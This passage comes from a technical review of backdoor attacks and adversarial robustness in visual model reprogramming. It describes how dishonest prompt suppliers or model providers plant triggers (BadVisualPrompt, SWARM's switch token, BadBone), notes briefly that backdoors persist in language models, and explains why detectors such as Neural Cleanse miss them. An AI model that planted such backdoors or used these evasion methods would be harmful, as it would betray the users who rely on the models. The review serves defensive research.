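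At 8/255, Paradigm 1 did not help. Paradigm 2 raised robust accuracy by 2.6 points and clean accuracy by 1.2, a small but useful gain for so few trainable values. Both paradigms helped more at 16/255. Paradigm 3 made by far the largest difference, but it changes the weights, so it does not answer the question Hou and colleagues set themselves. In their best-known comparison with other defences, which also uses Paradigm 3, a ResNet-18 reached 52.60% under AutoAttack, against 46.90% for the best adversarial training method they tested.

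The strongest evidence for the frozen versions comes from a much easier test, a three-layer network classifying MNIST digits. After ordinary training, FGSM at $\epsilon = 0.1$ (on a scale from 0 to 1) cut the network's accuracy from 90.8% to 2.6%. Paradigm 1 with $\lambda$ = 0.6 raised robust accuracy to 49.0% and lowered clean accuracy to 88.1%. Learning three values of $\lambda$ on adversarial examples raised robust accuracy to 66.8%, with clean accuracy at 90.6%. That is a large gain from three trainable numbers, but FGSM takes only one step, and a stronger attack might remove much of it.

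To use any of these versions, an engineer has to replace the operation in the network's layers, which someone who can only query a commercial image-recognition service cannot do. Replacing the operation also isn't model reprogramming by the usual definition, because it changes the function that the source model computes, even though the weights can stay the same.

### Why the results may not carry over to a new task

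The single prompt's failure is direct evidence that a pattern added to the input can do little to protect an ordinary model. C-AVP does not overturn this evidence, since it appears to succeed only when the attacker ignores the prompts. Hou and colleagues' results suggest that a few adjustments inside a network can protect it better, at least on an easy task. But the two groups used different models and attacks, so comparing their figures doesn't show how much better.

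Robustness may be easier to achieve on a new task in one respect, because the engineer can train the label mapping as well as the prompt. Zhou and colleagues adversarially trained a full-image prompt for an ordinary XCiT-S12 with a random mapping. It was only slightly more robust on CIFAR-10 than Chen and colleagues' single prompt, even though Zhou and colleagues used an attack half as large. Replacing the random mapping with a fully connected layer more than doubled the robust accuracy. Chen and colleagues had no such layer to train, so their result probably understates how robust a whole reprogrammed model can be.

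In other respects a new task is harder. C-AVP starts from a model that is right 95% of the time and needs prompts that preserve its answers. On a new task, each prompt would also have to help produce those answers, and the selection rule would have to compare confidences obtained through a label mapping. A poor mapping would make those confidences unreliable even without an attack. The prompts also depend heavily on the network they were trained for. When Xu and colleagues moved C-AVP's prompts from ResNet-18 to a wider ResNet that did the same task, clean accuracy fell to 10.24%, which is no better than guessing.

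Padding could cause a different problem for robust layers, because the picture fills only 2% of the canvas. If a layer combines 100 products, 98 from the frame and two from the picture, the median barely depends on the picture, and the operation would treat the only informative values as outliers. Convolutional layers, which ResNets mostly use, combine values from small patches and would be less affected, but a $\lambda$ learned on full-size photographs might still be wrong for a padded canvas.

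Neither group tested its method on a new task, so how much these difficulties would matter in practice is still unknown.

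## Backdoors planted in the prompt or its training data

A prompt that defends a model has to work against every perturbation an attacker might choose, which is largely why Chen and colleagues' single prompt did so badly. Planting a backdoor is much easier, because the attacker picks one trigger and one response in advance and the prompt only has to connect them.

Most of the evidence is for cases where the source model is clean and the attacker supplies a finished prompt, rather than poisoning the data from which the victim learns one.

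### How a prompt can store a trigger response

A pixel prompt is a fixed pattern, so a backdoor planted in it has to rely on the source model's existing units to detect the trigger. This works only in a nonlinear model, where the prompt can change whether a unit responds to the trigger.

Suppose a ReLU unit receives between −1 and 1 from a clean picture, another 4 if the trigger is present, and a constant $b$ from the prompt. With $b = -6$, the unit always outputs zero. With $b = -2$, it still outputs zero for every clean picture, but it outputs between 1 and 3 when the trigger is present. If this unit raises the score of the attacker's class, only the prompt with $b = -2$ has a backdoor. The unit causes no difference in clean accuracy between the two prompts, because it outputs zero for clean pictures with both.

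Training a backdoored prompt means searching for a pattern that has this effect across many units while still performing the ordinary task. The prompt stores only the settings for those units, and the source model's weights perform the rest of the computation.

A prompt can hold a backdoor even though it has few trainable values. Ren, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Copying My Prompt?*, compare about 60,000 in a typical frame with 25 million in a ResNet-50. (A 30-pixel frame on a 224×224 canvas actually has 69,840.) They expected the small size to make hidden behaviour difficult to embed, but they succeeded in embedding a backdoor that serves as a watermark, so that a developer can prove that someone copied a prompt. They report that it survives pruning and further training, so a victim may struggle to remove a malicious backdoor by these methods.

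A prompt of a few thousand pixels can be enough to carry a backdoor. In *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained an 80×80 square prompt (6,400 pixels) whose trigger worked on 99.98% of CIFAR-10 test pictures. The prompt was much worse at its ordinary task, classifying about 34% of clean pictures correctly.

### A dishonest prompt supplier

Huang and colleagues' BadVisualPrompt was the first backdoor attack on pixel prompts. They imagined a dishonest company that sells prompts as a service. A customer sends in training pictures, and the company returns a prompt for use with a public source model. The company knows the customer's data and controls the whole training process, including the prompt's shape and position, but it doesn't change the source model.

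The company plants the backdoor in the usual way, by adding a small black-and-white patch to 5% of the training pictures and changing their labels, but it trains only the prompt.

They tested the attack on three image classifiers and CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text descriptions. Two of the classifiers, ResNet-50 and BiT-M, were trained on ImageNet data, and the third was trained on Instagram photographs. Each table cell gives clean accuracy with a prompt without a backdoor, then with a backdoored one, and the attack success rate in brackets, all in percent.

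| Source model | CIFAR-10 | EuroSAT | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 54.99 → 54.75 (99.94) | 79.63 → 79.33 (99.59) | 60.95 → 59.91 (100.00) |
| BiT-M | 61.91 → 62.45 (100.00) | 85.72 → 86.22 (100.00) | 69.43 → 70.99 (100.00) |
| Instagram | 64.22 → 63.07 (99.50) | 84.96 → 85.96 (99.94) | 72.02 → 68.80 (99.90) |
| CLIP | 92.94 → 92.95 (99.99) | 96.91 → 96.46 (99.94) | 90.88 → 90.34 (100.00) |

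With a prompt that had no backdoor, the same patch produced the attacker's class about 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT and 20% on SVHN, roughly what one would expect if the patch had no effect. The backdoored prompt therefore accounts for nearly all of the effect. Accuracy on ordinary pictures rose in five of the 12 cases and fell by at most 3.2 points in the others, so a customer could not detect the backdoor by measuring it. (The paper's abstract gives a loss of 1.5 points on CIFAR-10, but the largest CIFAR-10 loss in the table is 1.15.)

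One prompt can also hold several backdoors. Huang and colleagues trained prompts so that a patch in each of three positions triggered a different class. The average success rate was above 95% in 11 of 12 cases. The exception was ResNet-50 on EuroSAT, at 78.47%, where one of the three classes had relatively few training pictures.

This is convincing evidence that a supplier with these powers can plant a backdoor. It doesn't show how often suppliers do so, because Huang and colleagues made all the prompts themselves and examined none in circulation. It is also unclear how many people would buy such prompts, because the CIFAR-10 prompt for ResNet-50 was only 55% accurate. A customer could do much better without a supplier by fitting only the label mapping, as in *You Only Reprogram Once*.

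### The trigger's position and size

With a backdoor in a model's weights, the trigger's position usually makes little difference. Huang and colleagues found that it matters a great deal when the backdoor is in the prompt. They resized each picture to fill the canvas and added the prompt on top, so a trigger in the picture's corner overlapped a prompt around the edge. They then moved a 4×4-pixel trigger, which resizing enlarged to 28×28, away from prompts of three shapes. These are their CIFAR-10 results:

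| Prompt | Gap between trigger and prompt | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Frame around all four edges | None | 99.95–100% |
| Frame around all four edges | 26 pixels | 84.08% |
| Frame around all four edges | 54 pixels | 17.76% |
| Stripe along one edge | None | 99.93% |
| Stripe along one edge | 19 pixels | 68.07% |
| Stripe along one edge | 68 pixels | 19.48% |
| Square in one corner | None | 99.98% |
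| Square in one corner | 18 pixels | 21.64% |

The amount of overlap with the frame hardly matters. Reducing it from 784 positions to 108 left the success rate almost unchanged. Distance matters much more, but it is not the only factor, since the square and the stripe gave very different results despite similar gaps of 18 and 19 pixels.

One likely reason is that the early layers of a ResNet combine only nearby pixels. A trigger far from the prompt can interact with it only in later layers, where the prompt may have less control. The CLIP model in these tests was a vision transformer, which can combine distant parts of a picture from its first layer. It was the only model for which a trigger in the centre still worked well.

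Making a central trigger larger did not help much. With ResNet-50, even an 8×8 patch, which covers a sixteenth of a CIFAR-10 image, succeeded only about 33% of the time. Optimising the patch's pattern together with the prompt helped more. A 4×4 patch then succeeded 61.56% of the time with ResNet-50 and 93% to nearly 100% of the time with the other models. But the optimised patch also succeeded 26.60% of the time on ResNet-50 with a clean prompt, so some of its effect comes from the source model's ordinary weaknesses.

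Huang and colleagues did not test padding the picture instead of resizing it, so these results may not apply in that case. With padding, no part of a 32×32 picture is more than 16 pixels from the prompt, which should help the attacker. However, a 2×2 trigger stays at 2×2 instead of growing to 14×14.

### Poisoned data without a dishonest supplier

An attacker who can only alter the training data has less control, because the victim chooses the prompt's shape, runs the training, and can inspect the pictures first. Huang and colleagues' success rates may not carry over to this case, because their training objective, as written, gives the average error on the altered pictures the same weight as the average error on the clean ones. A victim who trained on the mixed data in the ordinary way would give the altered 5% only about a twentieth of the total weight.

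*Not All Prompts Are Secure* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) adapted four older poisoning attacks to a frozen vision transformer with a trainable prompt. Across 17 tasks, the simplest attack, BadNets, succeeded 88.53% of the time on average, but it lowered average clean accuracy from 61.48% to 52.55%, a drop of about nine points that a careful victim might notice. The drop could differ for reprogramming, because these prompts were learned tokens inside the model rather than pixels, and each task had only 1,000 training images.

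The risk also exists when several organisations train a prompt together without sharing their data. *ShadowFPT* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that one dishonest participant out of 20 can plant a backdoor in a shared CLIP prompt, and that checking participants' prompt updates is not enough to prevent it.

### Defences against poisoned pixel prompts

Huang and colleagues tested seven defences against their own attack. Some examine the whole reprogrammed model, some only the prompt, and others check or clean each picture as it arrives. The results below are for the fixed black-and-white patch. AUC measures how well a detector separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

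| Defence | Level | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Model | Searches for an unusually small pattern that forces one class | Missed many backdoors on three models; many false alarms on CLIP |
| MNTD | Model | Trains a detector on the outputs of clean and backdoored models | AUC of 0.995 to 1 |
| Prompt detector | Prompt | Trains a small network to recognise backdoored prompts | 100% accuracy |
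| Fine-Pruning | Prompt | Removes the prompt's weakest pixels | Attack weakened only when clean accuracy also fell, except on CLIP |
| SentiNet | Input | Tests whether one region of a picture controls the prediction | Missed 0% to 35% of triggered pictures; rejected 9% to 11% of clean ones |
| STRIP | Input | Blends other pictures into the input and checks whether the prediction changes | Missed 0% to 1.4% of triggered pictures; rejected 1% to 4% of clean ones |
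| DAPAS | Input | Uses a denoising network to clean each picture | Attack success below 5%; clean accuracy fell by 38 to 52 points |

They conclude that all seven defenses are "either ineffective or impractical". That is fair for Neural Cleanse, which sometimes found the trigger's location without raising an alarm and sometimes raised an alarm after finding the wrong location, and for DAPAS, which ruined the classifier. Fine-Pruning worked on CLIP only because CLIP did well without any prompt, in which case the user can discard the prompt.

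The two trained detectors worked almost perfectly. Huang and colleagues call them impractical because each needs around 60 example prompts, and a customer who could train that many would not need to buy a prompt. Training 60 CIFAR-10 prompts would take 420 hours on their computing cluster, at the seven hours per prompt they report. But an independent auditor or a prompt marketplace could train a detector once and use it for many customers. It is less certain that the detectors would recognise unfamiliar attacks, because the hardest test changed the trigger's position but kept the same attack method.

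STRIP also did better than the paper's conclusion suggests. It missed 87.20% of pictures with the optimised central patch on ResNet-50, but only 3% to 8% on the other three models, where that patch was a much stronger attack. STRIP does add computation, because by default it runs the model on 100 blended copies of every picture.

A simpler remedy is replacing the prompt. This removes the backdoor, as Yang and colleagues note in their BadBone work, but the new prompt has to be trained on clean data or it may contain the same backdoor.

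### A prompt with two modes

SWARM, an attack by Yang, Bai and colleagues, uses a prompt that someone can switch between clean and malicious behaviour. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. SWARM adds 50 learned tokens for the ordinary task and one more that acts as the switch.

The attacker is a cloud provider that trains the prompt and runs the finished model for the customer. The trigger has little effect unless the provider adds a switch token, which it can leave out while the customer tests the service. Without the token, average accuracy across the 17 tasks was 61.50% on clean pictures and 60.82% on pictures with the trigger. With the token, clean accuracy was 59.95% and the attack succeeded 97.90% of the time.

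The detectors in the study failed largely because Yang, Bai and colleagues ran them with the switch off, when there was no active backdoor to find. One detector, Scale-Up, had an average AUC of 0.49, about the same as guessing. Two repair methods, which retrained the prompt on clean pictures, left the attack success rate above 96%.

The finding has limited relevance to reprogramming. SWARM's tokens enter the transformer after it has converted the picture, so its success rates can't be used as estimates for pixel prompts. As with SWARM, though, testing a reprogrammed model that someone else hosts only covers the version running at the time. A customer who holds a fixed copy of the prompt and runs the source model themselves avoids this problem.

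### Work from 2025 and 2026

Newer attacks have mostly moved away from pixel prompts. *Exposing Functional Fusion* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes VIPER, which replaces fixed tokens with a small network that generates new ones for each picture. The paper compares VIPER with SWARM, but three of the six pairs of SWARM numbers exactly match those from 2024, so the comparison is probably not an independent retest of SWARM.

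Liu and colleagues also trained backdoored prompts made of fixed tokens, which had an average attack success rate of 99.90% and a clean accuracy of 82.81%, compared with 87.77% for VIPER. They argue that a fixed prompt loses accuracy because the same values are used for both the ordinary task and the backdoor. However, the comparison doesn't include a fixed prompt without a backdoor, and a network that adapts to each picture might be more accurate even when neither has a backdoor. Huang and colleagues did include prompts without a backdoor, and found that the backdoor reduced accuracy very little.

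VIPER evaded Neural Cleanse, which flagged the wrong class. It also kept a success rate of nearly 100% after pruning removed 90% of the generator's weights. However, about 94% of the generator's weights were already close to zero, so pruning the smallest ones first would change very little. The closest equivalent to this generator in reprogramming is the extra network that computes sample-specific masks. Downloading such a network from an untrusted source might carry a similar risk, although VIPER's experiments did not test this.

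The most promising recent defence, *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026), checks CLIP's learned text prompts for backdoors. For each class, it searches for a faint change that pushes unrelated pictures into that class. If one class is much easier to force than the others, it treats the model as backdoored. It classified 47 of 50 models correctly, with an AUC of 0.973, compared with 0.495 for a version of Neural Cleanse adapted to the same task. Retraining on correctly labelled pictures that contained the reconstructed trigger reduced attack success to below 10% and changed clean accuracy by no more than about a percentage point.

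*Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which describes a different backdoor attack, also found CLIP-Inspector effective but notes that it is specialised to CLIP. In principle, it should be possible to adapt it to pixel prompts. It needs the model's weights and about 1,000 unlabelled pictures, and a user who has downloaded a prompt for a public source model has the weights and can easily get the pictures. But CLIP-Inspector looks for faint changes across the whole picture, while Huang and colleagues' trigger is a small, high-contrast patch. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have tried CLIP-Inspector on pixel prompts or independently repeated the 2023 defence tests.

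## Backdoors planted in the frozen source model

A backdoor in the source model is harder to avoid than one in the prompt, because reprogramming does not change the frozen weights that contain it. A victim can train a prompt on clean images and still get a classifier that the attacker controls.

### What freezing the weights does to a backdoor

Fine-tuning a downloaded model changes its weights, which can accidentally weaken a backdoor. In an example from *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), an attacker backdoors a classifier for German traffic signs and a user fine-tunes it on a smaller set of Belgian ones. A BadNets backdoor faded slowly during this training, and one made by hand disappeared after a single pass over the data. Only a backdoor built into the network's architecture survived. *Context is the Key* (2024), which covers backdoored vision transformers, reports that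 fine-tuning on more data weakened the backdoor further, and that fine-tuning on simple tasks such as removing rain from photographs eliminated it.

Freezing weights removes this accidental protection. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, designed an attack on ordinary transfer learning, in which users often freeze a model's early layers and train only the last one or two. The attacker alters the early layers so that a picture with the trigger produces almost the same internal values as a picture of the target class. The later layers then give both pictures the same answer, however the user trains them. The attack succeeded 96.6% of the time on handwritten digits and 100% of the time on traffic signs, faces and irises. Yao and colleagues tried four defences, and only training more of the layers disrupted the attack. According to *Poison-then-Hide*, the attack's success rate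 falls from 99% to 0% when the user fine-tunes every layer.

Language models show a similar pattern. Both *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) and *Obliviate* (2024) report that planted backdoors persist more when users train a small set of parameters than when they train all of them. Full fine-tuning does not reliably remove backdoors, though. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), a backdoor designed to last still worked 67% of the time after full fine-tuning on other tasks. It worked 100% of the time when that fine-tuning froze some parameters, or when full fine-tuning included clean examples of the original task.

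Full fine-tuning can even activate a backdoor. In *Poison-then-Hide*, the attacker suppresses a backdoor before releasing the model, and the victim's fine-tuning reactivates it. For a ResNet-50 fine-tuned to classify aerial photographs, the trigger worked 0.01% of the time before fine-tuning and 87.05% afterwards. Reprogramming might leave such a backdoor inactive because it doesn't update any weights, but a prompt might also activate it, and nobody has tested this.

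It is also unclear whether an ordinary active backdoor would keep working once a prompt is added to the input. The attack by Yao and colleagues relies on the frozen layers receiving the kind of picture the attacker prepared for. Reprogramming adds a pattern the attacker has never seen, which could disturb the match between triggered pictures and the target class.

### Preparing for a prompt that does not exist yet

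Yang and colleagues designed BadBone, published in May 2026, to deal with this problem. The attacker is a dishonest model provider who can train the source model and has data resembling the victim's. The victim, such as a medical research institute or an app developer, has little expertise in machine learning. The provider never sees the victim's prompt or interferes with its training, but recommends a label mapping, which the attack assumes the victim will use.

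The attacker alternates between two steps. In the first, they imitate the victim by freezing the model and learning a prompt on their own data. In the second, they freeze that prompt and train the model's weights to minimise

$$\gamma\,\ell_{trigger} + \beta\,\ell_{clean} + \alpha\,\ell_{source}$$

The first term rewards the attacker's chosen answer on target-task pictures with the trigger. The second rewards correct answers on target-task pictures without it, and the third rewards correct answers on ImageNet pictures. The attacker then learns a new prompt, because the old one was fitted to the model's previous weights, and repeats the process.

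The last two terms keep the model useful enough for someone to adopt. When Yang and colleagues used only the first term, the trigger worked every time on a ResNet-18, but clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 10.48%, about the same as guessing.

They argue that a simpler method could not capture the interaction between the prompt and the backdoor. However, one round of the two steps already reached a success rate of 79.72% on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.64% for the two rounds they normally used. A backdoor trained around one guessed prompt therefore usually works with the different prompt the victim later learns. Two rounds took about 11.5 hours on one A100 graphics processor, which anyone who supplies models could easily afford.

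### Results for three models and three tasks

Yang and colleagues attacked ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and BiT-M, all trained to classify ImageNet pictures. The target tasks were CIFAR-10, SVHN and EuroSAT. They gave half of each task's training pictures to the attacker and the other half to the victim. The victim resized each picture to fill the canvas, laid a 30-pixel frame over it, and used a hard-coded label mapping. The trigger was a white 10×10 square in the bottom right corner.

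They ran both a targeted and an untargeted attack, and the targeted one aimed for "automobile" on CIFAR-10. These are the results for ResNet-50, in percent, with the figures for a clean source model in brackets:

| Target task | Targeted attack: success rate | Targeted attack: clean accuracy | Untargeted attack: triggered pictures misclassified | Untargeted attack: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
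| CIFAR-10 | 98.66 (12.44) | 91.04 (51.58) | 94.88 (49.20) | 91.92 (51.58) |
| SVHN | 99.19 (22.96) | 93.16 (57.91) | 97.30 (42.51) | 94.10 (57.91) |
| EuroSAT | 96.92 (10.68) | 95.48 (75.68) | 95.52 (25.16) | 96.20 (75.68) |

The other models were just as vulnerable. Across all nine combinations of model and task, the untargeted attack made the model misclassify between 92.38% and 97.80% of triggered pictures. Choosing "cat" as the target class instead of "automobile" made little difference.

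A benign prompt on a clean ResNet-50 classifies about half of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. On the backdoored model it reaches 91.04%, because the attacker has already trained the weights on CIFAR-10 images. This makes the backdoored model look better than the clean one, though a victim who knew the usual accuracy might be suspicious. The victim could also test the model on ImageNet, where the attack lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.15% to about 72%. The drop would expose a provider who claimed to be distributing the standard weights, but not one who offered the model as its own.

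### The baseline is a clean model

The paper describes the 98.66% as a gain of 86.22 points over "the baseline", which is a clean ResNet-50 with an ordinary prompt, not an earlier attack. When tested on pictures with the white square, this baseline assigned 12.44% of them to "automobile". A tenth of CIFAR-10 pictures show automobiles, so the square had almost no effect. The baseline for SVHN is higher because the target was "1", the most common digit in that dataset.

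This control is sensible because it shows that the attacker's training caused the backdoor and that the white square doesn't simply confuse any classifier. But it doesn't test whether ordinary backdoors survive reprogramming. That would require planting a BadNets backdoor in an ImageNet classifier without considering prompts, reprogramming the classifier, and then trying the trigger, which Yang and colleagues did not do. They argue that an earlier attack on image encoders would not apply because it ignores the prompt, but they did not test that either. One reason to expect many ordinary backdoors to fail is that the victim's label mapping may discard the label the attacker chose.

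Comparing the two models' error rates on pictures with the trigger understates the damage from the untargeted attack. The clean ResNet-50 misclassified 49.20% of CIFAR-10 pictures with the trigger, but this is mostly ordinary error, because it misclassified 48.42% without the trigger. The trigger raised the backdoored model's error rate from 8.08% to 94.88%, an increase of 87 points, whereas the gap between the two models with the trigger is only 46 points.

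### Does the backdoor need the prompt?

Yang and colleagues say that the backdoor activates only when a learned prompt and the trigger are both present. If so, a user who inspected the downloaded model before training a prompt would see nothing wrong.

As evidence, they added the trigger to ImageNet pictures and ran them through the backdoored source model without a prompt. The model gave the attacker's label to 0.10% of the pictures. A clean model gave it to the same share, which is the share expected with 1,000 equally common classes.

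However, this test changes the pictures and also removes the prompt. The attacker's training used the trigger only on pictures from the target task, so the backdoor may have been inactive because these were ImageNet pictures rather than because the prompt was missing. Testing CIFAR-10 pictures with the trigger but no prompt would separate the two explanations, but the paper does not report such a test.

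Some of the published figures also look wrong. For each of the three models, the clean and backdoored versions have exactly the same error rate on triggered ImageNet pictures. For ResNet-50 that rate is 24.16%, but the main results imply that the backdoored version gets about 28% of ImageNet pictures wrong even without the trigger. Adding the trigger, a white square, is unlikely to make the model more accurate, so someone may have copied the clean model's figures into the wrong rows. These results are therefore not good evidence that the backdoor is dormant, although it may well be. Others could repeat the test using the public code.

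### When the victim departs from the attacker's guess

The attack does not depend on the exact form of the prompt. When the attacker had prepared a ResNet-18 for a frame prompt and the victim used a patch in a fixed position instead, the attack still succeeded 97.28% of the time on CIFAR-10. It also remained effective with a patch in a random position. The trigger's position mattered little too. Yang and colleagues' backdoor succeeded 99.04% of the time when they trained it with a trigger in the centre of the picture, whereas Huang and colleagues' backdoored prompts usually worked much less well with a central trigger.

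The attacker's data matter more. The next table shows results for a ResNet-18 that the attacker prepared with different datasets and the victim then reprogrammed for CIFAR-10. STL-10 contains photographs of objects similar to those in CIFAR-10, and UTKFace contains faces, which the attacker labelled by gender.

| Attacker's data | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 17.02% | 54.10% |
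| CIFAR-10 | 97.64% | 85.88% |
| STL-10 | 97.64% | 54.16% |
| UTKFace | 79.26% | 11.50% |

The STL-10 version is arguably the most worrying, because its clean accuracy nearly matches that of a model without a backdoor and so would not arouse suspicion. But its success rate needs checking, because it is identical to the CIFAR-10 figure to two decimal places. The change of data weakened the untargeted attack more. With STL-10, the model misclassified 74.74% of triggered pictures, but it already misclassified 53.42% of clean ones.

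The UTKFace result is not a real success. No victim would use a ten-class model with 11.50% accuracy, and a broken model that predicted "automobile" for most inputs would get a similar success rate without any trigger.

Yang and colleagues did not test other label mappings, and they acknowledge that the attack may work less well if the victim ignores the recommended one. A random mapping would probably disrupt the attack, but one fitted to the model's outputs might not, because the attacker has trained the model to give pictures of each target class a particular ImageNet label. A frequency-based mapping could therefore reproduce the attacker's pairing, and a fully connected layer might learn the same associations. The fully connected layer is worth testing because Zhou and colleagues got their best robust accuracy with one.

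### Six defences

Yang and colleagues tried three methods of detecting backdoors and three of removing them. They ran the detectors on six reprogrammed CIFAR-10 models, one targeted and one untargeted for each architecture. They applied the removal methods to the source model before learning a new prompt.

| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Searches for an unusually small pattern that forces one class | Missed all six models, with scores of 1.03 to 1.45 against a threshold of 2 |
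| ABS | Stimulates individual neurons and tries to reconstruct a trigger from any that behave suspiciously | Missed all six models |
| MNTD | Trains detectors on examples of clean and backdoored models | Flagged both BiT-M models but mostly missed the other four |
| NAD | Fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean pictures, then trains the original to imitate the copy's internal attention patterns | Left the targeted attack on ResNet-50 at 99.10% |
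| CLP | Removes channels (groups of units) that are unusually sensitive to changes in their input | Removed the backdoor from ResNet-18; clean accuracy fell from 77.52% to 52.10% |
| D-BR | Separates suspicious training pictures from clean ones, then makes the model unlearn the suspicious ones | Failed to remove the backdoor from ResNet-18; clean accuracy fell to 13.94% |

They suggest that most of these defences fail because the backdoor is dormant. Dormancy cannot explain why the detectors failed, though. The models the detectors examined already included a prompt, so the trigger alone was enough to activate the backdoor.

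Neural Cleanse has an obvious weakness against the untargeted attack, which does not force pictures into any single class. Its failure on the targeted attack is more surprising, since a small white square is the kind of trigger it looks for. *Poison-then-Hide* reports similar trouble with a different backdoor in ResNet-50. Neural Cleanse flagged none of five models while the backdoor was dormant and only one of five after fine-tuning had activated it. Even then, it did not list the true target among its five most suspicious classes. That trigger was a faint pattern across the whole picture, which a search for small patterns could easily miss.

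ABS may have been the wrong tool. Yang and colleagues note that the available version supports only CIFAR-10, and a program written for ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers might not suit an ImageNet network behind a prompt.

MNTD looks partly successful. Of its 50 detectors, 98% flagged the targeted BiT-M model and all flagged the untargeted one, while between 2% and 40% flagged each ResNet. But the paper does not report how many would flag a clean BiT-M model. If they flagged that too, the apparent success would be a false alarm. Huang and colleagues got nearly perfect results with MNTD on poisoned prompts, but they had trained it on examples of the same attack.

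Dormancy better explains NAD's failure. The defence trained the model on 50,000 ImageNet pictures that contained neither the trigger nor anything from the target task, so it was unlikely to change the units that respond to the trigger behind a prompt. On ResNet-50, NAD reduced the untargeted attack's success rate from 94.88% to 86.72%, but it also lowered clean accuracy by about seven points.

This is also the closest the study comes to a comparison with full fine-tuning. NAD updates the source model's weights, yet the targeted backdoor survived. Fine-tuning on clean pictures from the target task might work better, as it did for the traffic-sign classifier, but Yang and colleagues did not try it. Fine-tuning would also remove the main advantage of reprogramming, which is that one frozen model can serve many tasks.

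CLP did much better than the paper's conclusion suggests. Yang and colleagues count it as a failure because clean accuracy dropped by 25 points. But a clean ResNet-18 with a clean prompt reaches only 54.10% on the same task, just two points more than the repaired model. The victim mostly lost the extra accuracy that came from the attacker's training. CLP also uses only the model's weights, so it doesn't need the backdoor to be active.

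That result still comes from a single model, which is not quite the same as the one in the other tests. This ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 77.52% before the repair, compared with 85.88% in the NAD test, and the paper does not explain the difference. The paper also omits the repaired model's accuracy on ImageNet, which matters to anyone who wants to reuse the model for other tasks. An attacker who expected CLP could try to spread the backdoor over less sensitive channels.

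D-BR was poorly suited to this threat because it works by unlearning poisoned images, and a victim of BadBone has only clean ones. The attacker did all the poisoning before releasing the model.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent test of BadBone or of these defences against it. Other researchers have tried using reprogramming to detect backdoors in a source model (*Prompting the Unseen*, 2024) and to disable them (*REFINE*, 2025).

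## Reprogramming used to disable or detect backdoors

BadBone's backdoor survives the prompt that the victim learns, but two other studies use reprogramming to disable or detect backdoors. REFINE wraps a suspect model in a learned input transformation and a new label mapping, after which triggers almost never produce the attacker's answer. BProm reprograms a suspect model for an unrelated task and looks for signs of a backdoor in the results. These findings can be reconciled with BadBone because REFINE changes the input far more than an ordinary prompt does, and BProm never tests whether a trigger works through a prompt.

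### Why cleaning the input usually costs accuracy

A user who cannot change a suspect model's weights can still alter each picture before giving it to the model. *REFINE* (2025) compares several earlier defences that do this. ShrinkPad shrinks the picture and pads the edges. BDMAE hides parts of the picture and has another network fill them in. ZIP blurs the picture and restores it with an image generator.

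These defences have to disturb the whole picture because the user doesn't know which part is the trigger. Since the model's labels keep their old meanings, the disturbance must be strong enough to disable the trigger but weak enough that the model still classifies a truck as a truck. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with a BadNets backdoor, ShrinkPad reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 13.37%, but clean accuracy fell from 91.24% to 84.51%. ShrinkPad had no effect on a backdoor triggered by rotating the picture.

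Other defences try to reconstruct the trigger and then train a network to remove it. This avoids the trade-off if the reconstruction is accurate. One such defence, BTI-DBF, recovered a small BadNets square well, but not a faint picture of Hello Kitty blended over the whole image. The attack using the Hello Kitty trigger still had a success rate of 61.52% after the defence was applied.

### How shuffling the labels helps

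REFINE keeps the suspect model on its original task, such as classifying CIFAR-10 images. Its input transformation is a U-Net, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds one of the same size. Its label mapping is a fixed shuffle of the class labels in which no class keeps its own.

In one of the published label shuffles, the model's output "truck" means dog and its output "dog" means bird. If the U-Net passed a picture of a dog through unchanged, the model would output "dog", which the user would read as "bird". To get the right answer, the U-Net has to change the picture into one the model classifies as a truck.

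The shuffle forces the U-Net to redraw the picture, and nothing in particular leads it to redraw the trigger. Without the shuffle, the U-Net could do well by nearly copying its input, including the trigger. The shuffle also removes the need to preserve the features that made the model recognise a dog, so a large change need not reduce accuracy.

REFINE's developers support this idea with a theorem. If $F$ is the suspect model, $K$ its number of classes and $\tilde x$ the transformed version of a picture $x$, they claim that

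$$\mathbb{E}\,\|F(x)-F(\tilde x)\|_2 \le 2\alpha\sqrt{K}\,W_1(\mu,\tilde\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\tilde\mu$ are the distributions of the model's internal features before and after the transformation, and $W_1$ is the distance between them. The constant $\alpha$ depends on how closely a transformed picture is tied to its original. They conclude that a defence that barely moves the features cannot greatly change the prediction for a triggered picture.

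That conclusion is reasonable for a single picture, but the theorem is wrong as stated, so the case for REFINE rests on its experiments. Suppose there are only two pictures, a cat and a truck, which are equally common, and the transformation swaps them. The swap leaves the overall distribution of features unchanged, so $W_1$ is zero, and $\alpha$ is 2. The theorem implies that the predictions cannot change, but both do. The proof picks the classes whose scores change most for each pair of pictures, then treats those classes as if they were the same for every pair.

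### What the U-Net learns from

The user trains the U-Net on unlabelled pictures of the kind the suspect model already classifies. The suspect model labels each unaltered picture, and the training treats its answer as correct. The loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{ce} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{sup}$$

The cross-entropy term $\mathcal{L}_{ce}$ preserves accuracy. It is small when the output of the whole chain, including the shuffle, matches the suspect model's output for the unaltered picture.

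The supervised contrastive term $\mathcal{L}_{sup}$ makes transformed pictures of one class resemble each other and differ from those of other classes. If $P(i)$ is the set of other pictures in the batch with the same label as picture $i$, it is

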